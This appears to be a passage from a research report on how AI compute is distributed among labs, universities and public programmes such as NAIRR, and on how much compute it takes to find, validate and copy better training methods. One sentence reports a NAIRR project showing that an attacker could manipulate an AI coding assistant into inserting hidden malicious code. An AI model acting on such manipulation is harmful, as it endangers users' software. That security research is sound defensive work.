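Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, and the combined share of all five labs at probably less than half. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but some were not yet installed. The five medians in the table add up to 38 percent of the total if 16 million were running, or 51 percent if only 12 million were.

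Most of the world's AI chips may therefore be outside the top labs, but many of these are unavailable to other researchers because they serve advertising and recommendation systems, or companies that run finished models. The leading labs' compute has also been growing faster than everyone else's. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, and in 2025 it quadrupled while the world's total tripled. The ranking may have changed since December 2025, because Anthropic has rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

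Smaller developers spend far less on research compute. Epoch AI found that Z.ai spent $183 million on it in the first half of 2025, about an eleventh of Anthropic's rate.

### Access that depends on more than price

A cloud company with too few chips for all its customers can raise prices until some of them leave. It can also choose its customers by other criteria. In 2026, cloud companies usually preferred customers that would sign the long contracts described earlier, which shut out many young companies.

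Payment in advance has a similar effect. If a start-up rents 1,000 GPUs for a year at $10 an hour each and the supplier wants a quarter of the money first, the start-up must pay about $22 million before it runs an experiment. A large company can borrow that sum cheaply, but a start-up may have to sell shares to raise it, which makes its research more expensive even at the same hourly price.

Many developers have instead partnered with a cloud company, which invests in them and receives much of the money back as rent for its chips. During the first GPU shortage, The Information reported that start-ups were raising capital from Microsoft, Google and Amazon to get GPUs. Others wrote bots that searched cloud companies' websites for available servers. No start-up can now match the scale of Anthropic's partnerships. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic agreed large expansions with Amazon and Google and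 added CoreWeave as a supplier. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely causes of the tight market in early 2026.

Nvidia also influences who gets chips. A start-up with one of the guarantees described earlier can sign contracts that an equally good start-up without Nvidia's support can't.

Universities more often ration computing time by application. The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) describes the application process. Researchers write up to three pages, including a calculation of the computing time they need. Reviewers meet about once a month, a decision can take three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Small requests get an answer within two weeks.

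One request, cited as an excellent example, asked for enough computing time for 200 training runs of about 500 hours each on an A100, the generation before the H100. The team would have needed almost three years to do this on four A100s of its own. A grant like this lets a university group run experiments that would take too long on its own hardware. But the group has to plan its experiments months ahead, while a researcher with a standing share of a lab's cluster can change course after each result.

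*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and had 350 approved projects under way by April 2025. Applicants need time and experience to write a convincing request. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 percent of the users of NSF's national computing systems and used roughly three quarters of the computing time, Allen and Taufer report. These universities employ many of the people who do this kind of work, so their larger share doesn't prove unfair treatment.

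### What public programmes provide

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for a shared portal, training and support, while the chips come from existing supercomputers and donors.

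In September 2025, the supercomputers open to NAIRR projects had 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation and more than 800 A100s, according to Michael and Middelkoop. NAIRR teams share these GPUs with other scientists. NSF also announced a donation of one million H100 GPU-hours from the cloud company Voltage Park. Nvidia offers selected projects at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). At eight GPUs per server, this minimum comes to about 23,000 GPU-hours.

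The last column of this table shows how quickly OpenAI's whole stock at the end of 2025 could have supplied the same computing.

| Public resource | H100-hours, approximate | Time on OpenAI's stock |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon's 4,000 GPUs for a year | 80 million | 2 days |
| NAIRR's H100-generation GPUs for a year | 12 million | 7 hours |
| Voltage Park's donation | 1 million | 35 minutes |
| Nvidia's minimum grant to one project | 23,000 | 50 seconds |

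The comparison exaggerates OpenAI's research advantage because half of its chips were serving customers, but doubling the times to allow for this barely changes the result. A single university project with four GPUs, however, would need eight months to get 23,000 GPU-hours.

Companies that donate computing can also suspend their offers. Nvidia, Amazon and Google had paused their cloud offers to NAIRR in September 2025, though Nvidia's was open again by June 2026. Public supercomputers are also eventually retired. In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated the NAIRR pilot's total capacity at about 5,000 H100-equivalents, seven eighths of it from Summit, a supercomputer due to retire that October.

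According to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), Britain's AI Research Resource began with £250 million for two supercomputers, in Cambridge and Bristol, and the government has promised to make it twenty times larger by 2030. OpenAI's compute grew by nearly as much in the two years to the end of 2025.

Some universities are buying their own GPUs. UT Austin (2025) claims the most AI computing power in academia, counting Horizon. Harvard was considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster of roughly 1,100 GPUs, open to the whole university. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year at late November rates would cost about the same, so buying makes sense for a university that can keep the machines busy for several years and pay for staff and electricity.

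### What researchers say they lack

Academic surveys confirm that most groups have little hardware, but the main ones are now out of date. In the 2024 survey that found a typical limit of about four GPUs, 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, so most could not rent more GPUs when a project needed them.

In a survey that CSET published in 2023, many AI researchers said their work needed talent more than compute. This supports the view that good people matter more than chips, though only for the years before most of the shortage. Researchers also choose projects that fit their hardware, so someone who studies sentence structure on two GPUs may report no lack of compute because they have never considered a project that needs two thousand.

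### GPUs, publication and citations

How far unequal access to chips determines who contributes to AI depends on whether contributions are measured in models or research papers. Companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026). *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,517 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, and senior authors from universities led about three quarters of those papers.

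Hao and colleagues drew their sample from 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024, of which 5,889 were about foundation models. They added more than 600 papers rejected by or withdrawn from the ICLR conference. They used a language model to extract the number and type of GPUs from each paper, then calculated the GPUs' combined peak speed. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

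The survey was necessary because only about a sixth of the papers gave a number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the author's survey answer for 140 papers, and in 46 percent of them the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some authors hadn't counted the GPUs used for experiments that were left out of the final version.

The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Papers on pretraining used significantly more GPUs than the rest, but Hao and colleagues found no strong difference between universities and companies. Citations rose modestly with the number of GPUs and more clearly with their combined speed.

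The evidence on GPU access and acceptance is weaker than parts of the paper suggest. Its introduction links greater GPU access to higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, but only ICLR makes its rejected papers public. Rejected ICLR papers used fewer GPUs on average and had fewer authors than accepted ones, but the distributions for the two groups were "very similar". This gives little reason to think that a few more GPUs would get a paper accepted.

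The link between GPUs and citations does not show that GPUs caused the success either. A famous group attracts grants, students and readers, so it would have more GPUs and more citations even if neither affected the other. Funders and companies also give computing time to researchers with a good record, so success leads to more hardware. Some subjects, such as AI agents, need a lot of compute and also attract citations because they are fashionable. Where GPUs do raise citations, it may be because they let a team build something useful. A team that pretrains and releases a model gets cited by researchers who use it, whether or not its paper contains a new idea.

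A larger study can remove some of these effects. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It measured the combined peak speed of the largest set of GPUs each paper reported. The median in 2025 was 1,248 trillion FLOP/s, equal to four A100s and only a quarter more than one H100.

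GPU power was far more concentrated than citations. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20 percent of papers with the most GPU power accounted for at least 84 percent of that power but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. Of these papers, 14.5 percent were among the most-cited 10 percent, compared with 9.1 percent of the others.

Chen and colleagues then compared papers from the same year, conference and topic, adjusting for team size. In a citation ranking of 100 papers from the same year and topic, ten times the GPU power was associated with a position about 3.5 places higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). A different method of ranking papers across fields gave a difference of 1.3 places, with an interval that included zero. GPU power explained less than half a percent of the variation in rank beyond what the other factors explained. Adjusting for the authors' earlier citations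 and their institutions' standing weakened the link slightly further.

The true link could be stronger, because the measure counts four GPUs running for a day the same as four running for a year, and errors of this kind usually make a relationship look weaker. Fewer than two fifths of the papers reported enough detail to be usable. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

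A more serious limit of both studies is that they can count only research that was done. If a group with four GPUs drops an idea because it can't test it, the idea never appears in the data, so the studies would miss even severe inequality in who can test their ideas. NSF could measure this inequality by holding a lottery among NAIRR proposals of similar quality, then comparing what the winners and losers produce over the next few years, including work that never reaches a conference.

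### Useful research that needs few chips

Almost half of the papers Hao and colleagues studied were about running finished models, and about a third of all the papers were empirical studies of existing models. This work includes looking for security flaws, testing whether models are reliable, building better tests and explaining how models reach their answers. Theory needs even less hardware. In language processing, Chen and colleagues found the lowest GPU use in subjects such as syntax and sentiment analysis.

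In one NAIRR project, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting hidden malicious code, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. A Cornell University team used one of NAIRR's small start-up grants for KnotGym, a virtual world in which AI systems tie and untie knots, and found that the systems performed worse as the knots became more complex. The work led to a paper at NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. In a third project, doctoral students at the University of Utah are testing the reliability of compressed models, which small organisations can afford to run, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

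Most of this research still depends on chips owned by other organisations. Hao and colleagues found that researchers most often worked with Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download. If Meta had kept them private, many small projects would have had nothing comparable to study. Other researchers pay to send questions to a company's model. They don't need their own GPUs, but they usually can't examine the model's internal workings, and the company can change or withdraw the model during a study.

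Shared hardware can let research groups run some experiments that they lack the chips to run themselves. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF project at Northeastern University, uses a supercomputer to let researchers examine the internal computations of large models that they could not afford to host.

Shared access to finished models is less helpful to people who want to invent better ways of training them. COLM, a conference on language models, asks its reviewers to remember that most researchers lack large-scale compute. Its guidelines describe publishing small-scale results as a bet, since some will fail at larger sizes. A university group can publish such a result after a few weeks on four GPUs, but testing whether the method works at full size usually takes a lab with thousands.

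## How much computing it takes to find a better training method

Researchers usually discover a better training method by running a small experiment that compares it with the method it would replace. To validate it, they must show that it is still better in a model of the size a lab wants to build, combined with the rest of the training recipe. Validating a method can take thousands of times as much computing as discovering it.

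### Barnett's catalogue of 36 methods

Barnett wanted to know whether a legal limit on computing would stop people from improving training methods. He listed 36 pretraining methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those carried over from the companies' earlier models. For each method, he estimated the total number of operations needed to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. Where he could, he also recorded the combined peak speed of the hardware.

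He then counted how many of the methods would have fitted under two caps. One limited a research team to eight H100s. The other limited it to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Either cap would have ruled out only about half of the methods. At 35 percent utilisation, eight H100s perform 2 × 10^21 FLOP in about eight days, so a small university group could do the work that either cap allows.

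"About half" is a generous reading of Barnett's table. Of the 36 methods, 21 fall under the GPT-2 cap, but nine of those used a negligible number of operations. Among the 27 that needed training runs, only 12 fall under the cap. Barnett gives hardware figures for just 23 methods, of which 13 or 14 fit on eight H100s. Ten of the 13 methods without a hardware figure are among the 12 that took more than 10^22 FLOP, and nine of those ten would have kept eight H100s busy for nine months or more. The share within reach of a group with eight H100s is therefore probably below half.

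### Many operations or many chips at once

Methods also differ in the kind of computing they need, as four examples from Barnett's table show. The last two columns convert his figures into H100s.

| Method | Year | Operations, FLOP | Hardware, by peak speed | Time on one H100 at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | less than a tenth of an H100 | 32 hours |
| ZeRO | 2019 | negligible | 51 H100s | not applicable |
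| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 H100s | 3 weeks |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | unknown | 35 years |

The Transformer is the network design behind almost all current language models. Its inventors at Google trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight P100s, Nvidia chips from 2016. They had to train models fully because nobody could tell from the design alone how well a model would predict text.

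Developing ZeRO took many chips, but only for a short time. In ordinary training on several GPUs, each GPU keeps its own copy of the records that the training procedure needs. ZeRO saves memory by dividing these records among the GPUs. The arithmetic comes out the same, so its inventors at Microsoft did not have to train a model to the end to check its quality. But the amount of memory saved depends on the number of GPUs, so they could measure it only on a large cluster. A group with one GPU could have had the idea and written the code, but could not have seen the benefit.

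FlashAttention speeds up attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with others, by moving less data in and out of the GPU's main memory. It is a good subject for a small team that understands the hardware well, because it works on a single GPU and leaves the result unchanged. Its inventors still trained several models to show how much time it saved.

Developing multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took nearly 10,000 times as many operations as developing the Transformer. Among methods that needed real training runs, the number of operations used grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The hardware used across all the methods studied grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continued, the median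 method of 2028 would take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. Harvard's Kempner cluster would need a month to develop one such method.

The growth may partly reflect who did the research. Seven of the eight methods from 2024 came from Meta or DeepSeek, which had thousands of GPUs. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware also ran more operations. A team with a large cluster has little reason to look for the smallest experiment that would show that its method works.

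### What published papers leave out

The figures in the catalogue understate the computing researchers used, because papers rarely count failed attempts. A common conference checklist now includes a question about whether the whole project took more computing than the reported experiments. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026), a paper on language models that read raw bytes, reports that it took "substantially more". *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports about 3,624 GPU-hours of pretraining, excluding pilot runs and failed sweeps. Neither paper gives the total, so there is no good multiplier to apply to Barnett's numbers.

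Researchers under a cap might also need less computing than their predecessors used, because they would have reason to economise. If the cap applied to hardware, they could run the same chips for longer. Barnett therefore treats his estimates as a lower bound on past use but not on what discovery requires. The estimates may undercount past use and overlook possible savings. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

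The choice of models also matters, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep many of their methods secret, and those methods may have needed larger experiments. The catalogue leaves out reinforcement learning and other training that follows pretraining. Barnett also did not count the computing used in the earlier research that each paper relied on.

For a team short of chips, the most important omission is validation. Few of the papers tested their methods at large scale, and Barnett notes that later work to confirm a method may take much more computing than the first paper. In his table, for example, an early study of 8-bit formats in 2022 used 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A year later, FP8-LM, which applied 8-bit training to large language models, used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20 times as much. DeepSeek still ran its own trials before using 8-bit training in V3.

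### Why a small test can miss a large gain

Scale-dependent innovations save a larger share of compute as training runs grow, so a small test isn't enough to measure their benefit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that two such innovations account for most of the measured progress in pretraining.

The researchers began with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer activation function, the simple formula applied between multiplications, saved 17 percent by this measure. A better way of encoding each token's position saved 44 percent, and changes to how the network rescales its internal values saved 87 percent. Newer schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far each training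 step moves the parameters, saved less than 5 percent.

(A saving of 44 percent here means that the older version needs 1.44 times as much compute.)

Together, the methods they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Published estimates for methods they could not test add another factor of less than 10, so the total gain is less than 100-fold. By contrast, Ho and colleagues had estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

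To look for the missing gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. The LSTM is the older design that the Transformer replaced, and it reads text one token at a time while updating a running memory. The models had between 1.6 million and about 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100s, Nvidia chips from 2017. For each design, the researchers fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute:

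loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can get below on this text. A and α are constants that differ between designs. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger exponent means that the loss falls faster as compute grows, so the LSTM falls further behind at larger sizes. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C operations:

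LSTM compute ÷ Transformer compute = constant × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ constant × C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The measured advantage was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP, which an H100 performs in three seconds, and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. It reaches roughly 10,000-fold on the fitted curves at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the study takes as the frontier of 2025.

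The Transformer was easy to notice in small tests because its advantage was large even there. A method with a smaller advantage at that scale could fail the same tests. Suppose a new design needs 11 percent more compute than the old one at 10^18 FLOP, but its relative efficiency improves 1.3-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. A team that tests it only at 10^18 FLOP will drop it, even though it would need less than a third of the old design's compute at 10^23. The team could test both designs at several small sizes and compare how quickly they improve, but chance variation between runs makes a small difference in those rates hard to see, and the rates may change at larger sizes.

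Small experiments have misled the field in this way before. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The rule gave too little data to large models, partly because it was based on small experiments. It did little harm at the sizes they had tested, but at the scale of frontier models in 2025 it would have wasted almost nine tenths of the compute. DeepMind published a better rule in 2022, known as Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it. In Barnett's table, the Chinchilla experiments took 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2,600 times as much as those in the Transformer paper.

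Barnett's "half" counts every method equally, so its meaning changes once each method's gain is compared with the compute needed to find it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM by 2025. The move to Transformers under Kaplan's rule contributed a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla rule contributed nearly 10. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the move to Transformers accounts for about two thirds of the total and the Chinchilla rule for almost a quarter. The most valuable method in the catalogue was therefore among those that took the least compute to discover, while the second most valuable took about 84,000 H100-hours.

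### Progress at small scale and at the frontier

Cunningham and colleagues read this work as showing that pretraining methods improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. The first figure matches a gain of just under 100-fold over 11 years. The second is slightly higher than Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.23-fold a year, or 6,930-fold in total, from 2012 to 2023.

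Most of the frontier's extra progress came from using old discoveries in larger training runs, so the difference between the two rates does not mean that frontier labs discovered methods faster. If a lab trained the same modern design every year with more compute and no new ideas, its advantage over an LSTM would still grow by about 63 percent a year, but it would show no progress compared with an ordinary Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from the same study that the gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been only 155-fold if every training run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

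It is uncertain how much larger the frontier rate is. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the difference between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. The central estimate in this check was 3,360-fold, about half the figure in their main results. Few people have studied how to train LSTMs at large sizes, so better settings could shrink the gap further.

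Other evidence suggests that the study understates the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts, the design behind DeepSeek V3's biggest saving, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain was still growing as compute increased. The two estimates differ widely, but under either one, a small test would underestimate the method's benefit.

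*Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports the slow rate at small scale. The study combined model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP (about eight hours on an H100), and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest recipe and text together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. This is close to the other small-scale figure, but partly by coincidence, because the two studies measure different changes. The data study starts from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and gets most of its gain from better text. Gundlach and colleagues include the change from LSTMs to Transformers and leave data out of their total.

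In the data study, better text gave a 12-fold gain over the whole period and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. This makes data research attractive to a team with few chips, since it can compare two ways of filtering text overnight. The result may not carry over to large models, though. A small model can absorb only a little, so it benefits from careful selection, while a large model can make use of poorer text and may do worse if strict filtering makes it train repeatedly on the same pages. Forethought mentions a study in which unfiltered text worked best once there was enough compute.

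### From a promising result to a reliable method

Recent work on Muon shows that a team can test a new training method with eight GPUs. Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) tested a faster version on a public benchmark for training a 124-million-parameter model as quickly as possible. Such a benchmark helps small teams because it gives them a well-tuned training recipe to beat, and they need to change only the optimizer.

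*Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) describes another variant, which its developers tested on eight H100s, exactly Barnett's hardware cap. On the smallest model, it lowered the loss from 3.1980 to 3.1945, a convincing improvement because repeated runs varied by only about 0.0005. On the largest, with 600 million parameters, the developers ran each method once, and the new method's loss was 0.0005 lower than the next best, which could easily be chance. They could settle that comparison by repeating the runs, which take only about four hours each on these GPUs.

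Even a modest increase in model size can require more computing than a small group has. *DGA-Muon* (2026) tests another variant on a model of 1.38 billion parameters, and reports that limited computing kept some experiments small, especially those meant to show which parts of the method matter.

Large runs also create problems that small ones don't. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a large mixture-of-experts model, describes three from using Muon at that scale. The developers had to divide Muon's calculations among many GPUs without repeating work, and move its records out of GPU memory between steps. They also had to limit the model's attention scores, which tended to grow under Muon. A team training a small model on one server would have little reason to solve the first two and might not notice the third.

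A method also has to work with the rest of the training setup. When Gundlach and colleagues tested four improvements separately, the results implied a combined gain of 3.43-fold, but reversing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33-fold. They also found that papers introducing a method usually report larger gains than later papers that use it for comparison. A lab that trusted the original papers and multiplied their gains together would badly overestimate the gain in its next model.

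Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI says the need to check for this is one reason experiments use most of labs' computing.

A team with few chips can expect to discover methods with a large advantage at every size, faster ways of doing the same arithmetic on one GPU, and promising optimizers or data filters. It needs brief access to a large cluster to test ways of dividing work among GPUs. Only large training runs can confirm that a small gain lasts, a method stays stable, or a rule for scaling up is right. Compute can also help with discovery. Forethought argues that a method whose advantage grows with scale is easier to recognise in larger experiments, because even a crude version then beats a well-tuned rival.

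### The records that would settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how much computing they spend on experiments in each area of research, and how this changes over time. These figures would show how much computing discovery and validation use, but not whether small tests identify the right ideas. To show that, a lab would have to publish a log of the ideas it tested, including the failures, with the compute used and the gain measured at each size. The lab could withhold the details of each method and still show how often one that beat the alternatives at 10^21 FLOP still did so at 10^23.

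An ordinary log would still not show which ideas labs wrongly reject after small tests, because labs rarely test them again. A lab can find such ideas by testing a random sample of its rejects at a larger size. The team with 1,000 H100s described earlier tries 300 ideas a month at 10^21 FLOP and drops 270 of them. Testing three of those 270 at 10^22 FLOP would take about 24,000 GPU-hours, or 3 percent of the team's monthly compute.

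After a year, the team would have tested 36 rejected ideas. If several of them did well, small tests would be a poor guide, and teams with few chips would be missing good methods without knowing it. If none did, as many as 8 percent of the team's rejections could still be mistakes, or about 260 of the 3,240 ideas it rejects in a year. Several labs would have to pool their results to narrow that range, and some of the tests would have to use well over 10^22 FLOP to catch gains that appear only in the largest models.

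## How efficiency methods spread between firms and who gains from them

A lab that copies a tested method can skip much of the work of finding it. In April 2024, Meta published a paper on multi-token prediction, after experiments that took around 500,000 GPU-hours on A100s and H100s. DeepSeek, which only had to read the paper and run its own trials, used a modified version in V3 that December. Meta's experiments took almost a fifth as many GPU-hours as V3's main training run.

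In economics, a spillover is a benefit that others get from one firm's research without paying for it. Denain and Wu point out that labs spend most of their research compute on exploration, so a rival that learns what works could match a result with a fraction of the original compute. Spillovers might therefore partly make up for a lab's lack of hardware, although labs with plenty of compute can copy methods too.

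### A gap of ten to one

Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that an efficiency method helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If all three adopt the same saving, that ratio does not change.

Suppose a leading lab has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10. A method that gets the same result with a third of the compute triples a lab's effective compute.

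| Who gets the saving | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Both labs, threefold | 300 | 30 | 10 |
| Only the follower, threefold | 100 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Only the leader, threefold | 300 | 10 | 30 |
| Both labs, but the saving grows with scale | 720 | 30 | 24 |

In the last row, the saving is threefold at the follower's size and grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, the same rate at which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew. Few methods depend so strongly on scale, but a method whose saving grew only 1.2-fold would still widen the ratio from 10 to 12.

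The ratio can also be converted into a delay. If both labs' effective compute grows at the same rate, then:

follower's delay in years = log(ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth of effective compute)

OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, and pretraining methods improved about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier, which together suggest that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap puts the follower 12 months behind. A threefold saving that only the follower has would cut that lag to a little over six months, while the scale-dependent saving would lengthen it from 12 months to nearly 17. To catch up, the follower needs a tenfold saving that the leader never adopts.

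### Cheaper access and a higher frontier

A saving shared between firms can still change a lot for those behind the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a developer can get higher performance from the same budget. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) had drawn the same distinction for training data.

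Pilz and colleagues write the relationship as two steps:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance is f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations at current hardware prices, and f_a converts the operations into performance with current methods. Both functions rise over time, so the spending needed for a given level of performance falls (the access effect), and the performance possible at a given level of spending rises (the performance effect).

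In the example above, only the leader initially has a capability that needs 30 units of effective compute. After both labs triple their efficiency, the follower has it too, but the leader has moved from 100 units to 300 and may have capabilities that no lab had before.

Efficiency gains can greatly widen access to a given level of AI performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A drop that large helps university groups a lot, even if the richest labs gain as much or more.

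The value of the leader's advantage depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader has almost nothing left to gain and followers can catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect the same wherever better performance stops being useful, as with a filter that already catches most harmful messages. In trading or litigation, where the reward comes from beating an opponent, a firm with a slightly better model may take most of the profit.

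The basic model also assumes that every developer's budget stays constant. The gap widens when budgets can change, because the biggest investors have raised their spending fastest.

### Papers and open weights

Once a method is published, any lab can use it, whatever the size of the lab that invented it. The table shows where each of three methods was published and a later model from another developer that used it, though not necessarily the first to do so.

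| Method | First published | Later use | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta, April 2024 | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 8 |
| Compressed keys and values | DeepSeek V2, May 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 |

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. The usual method trains a second model, often as large as the main one, to predict how well each answer will score. GRPO drops the second model and instead has the main model write several answers to the same question, then rewards those that score above the group's average.

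DeepSeek, a lab with limited compute, published the GRPO training method in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the field, had used it in its Nemotron models by the spring of 2025, little more than a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic may have adopted it sooner or not at all. They don't publish their training recipes, so outsiders mostly can't see how much the leading labs gain from methods developed under chip shortages.

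Release dates overstate how long labs took to decide to adopt a method. Kimi K2's developers must have chosen its design well before its release in July 2025, because they had to test the design and train the model first. A lab that has just begun a large training run will also usually finish it before changing the design.

Open weights, the parameters of a finished model that anyone may download, spread the capability itself. The recipient gets it without paying for the training run and can see the network's structure, but not the training data or the failed experiments. Pilz and colleagues treat this as a way around the compute barrier altogether. A small lab can fine-tune a model that it could never have trained, though the leading firm's engineers can fine-tune the same model.

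### Researchers who change employers

People who change firms bring knowledge that papers leave out, including which ideas failed. If a new recruit tells the team with 1,000 H100s that 100 of the 300 ideas on its monthly list have already failed elsewhere, the team can skip 100 small tests. That saves about 80,000 GPU-hours, worth $236,000 at the H100 rental price of late November 2026.

Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that efficiency improvements at the leading labs were by then spreading mainly through staff who switched companies. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French developer Mistral, but Ho notes that many others go from universities to rich companies. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho estimates that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting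 for living costs.

Job advertisements suggest that American labs are also better placed to hire people who know their rivals' methods. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that American labs asked for 5.5 years of experience on average, compared with 1.6 for Chinese labs. Among Chinese advertisements that gave an explicit figure, the average was 3.4 years. Many Chinese advertisements are aimed at students, who have had little chance to learn what goes on inside other labs.

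About 85 percent of the advertised jobs at the leading American labs were in San Francisco, where a researcher can change employers without moving house. California law also generally prevents employers from forbidding staff to join a competitor. Hiring therefore probably does more to keep the compute-rich labs level with one another than to help labs with less compute. But the advertisements only show whom a firm wants to hire, and a single experienced recruit can help a lab with little compute a great deal.

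### Reconstruction from hints

Firms can sometimes reproduce a method just from knowing that it works. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, but it withheld the training details and showed users only a summary of the steps, giving competitive advantage as one reason. Four months later, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with open weights and a paper describing the training.

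Several other labs followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and its guess for o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times as much. Ho had heard that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, the fastest lab to copy OpenAI also had plenty of compute. These intervals are counted from OpenAI's announcement, but the company had probably finished the work some time before.

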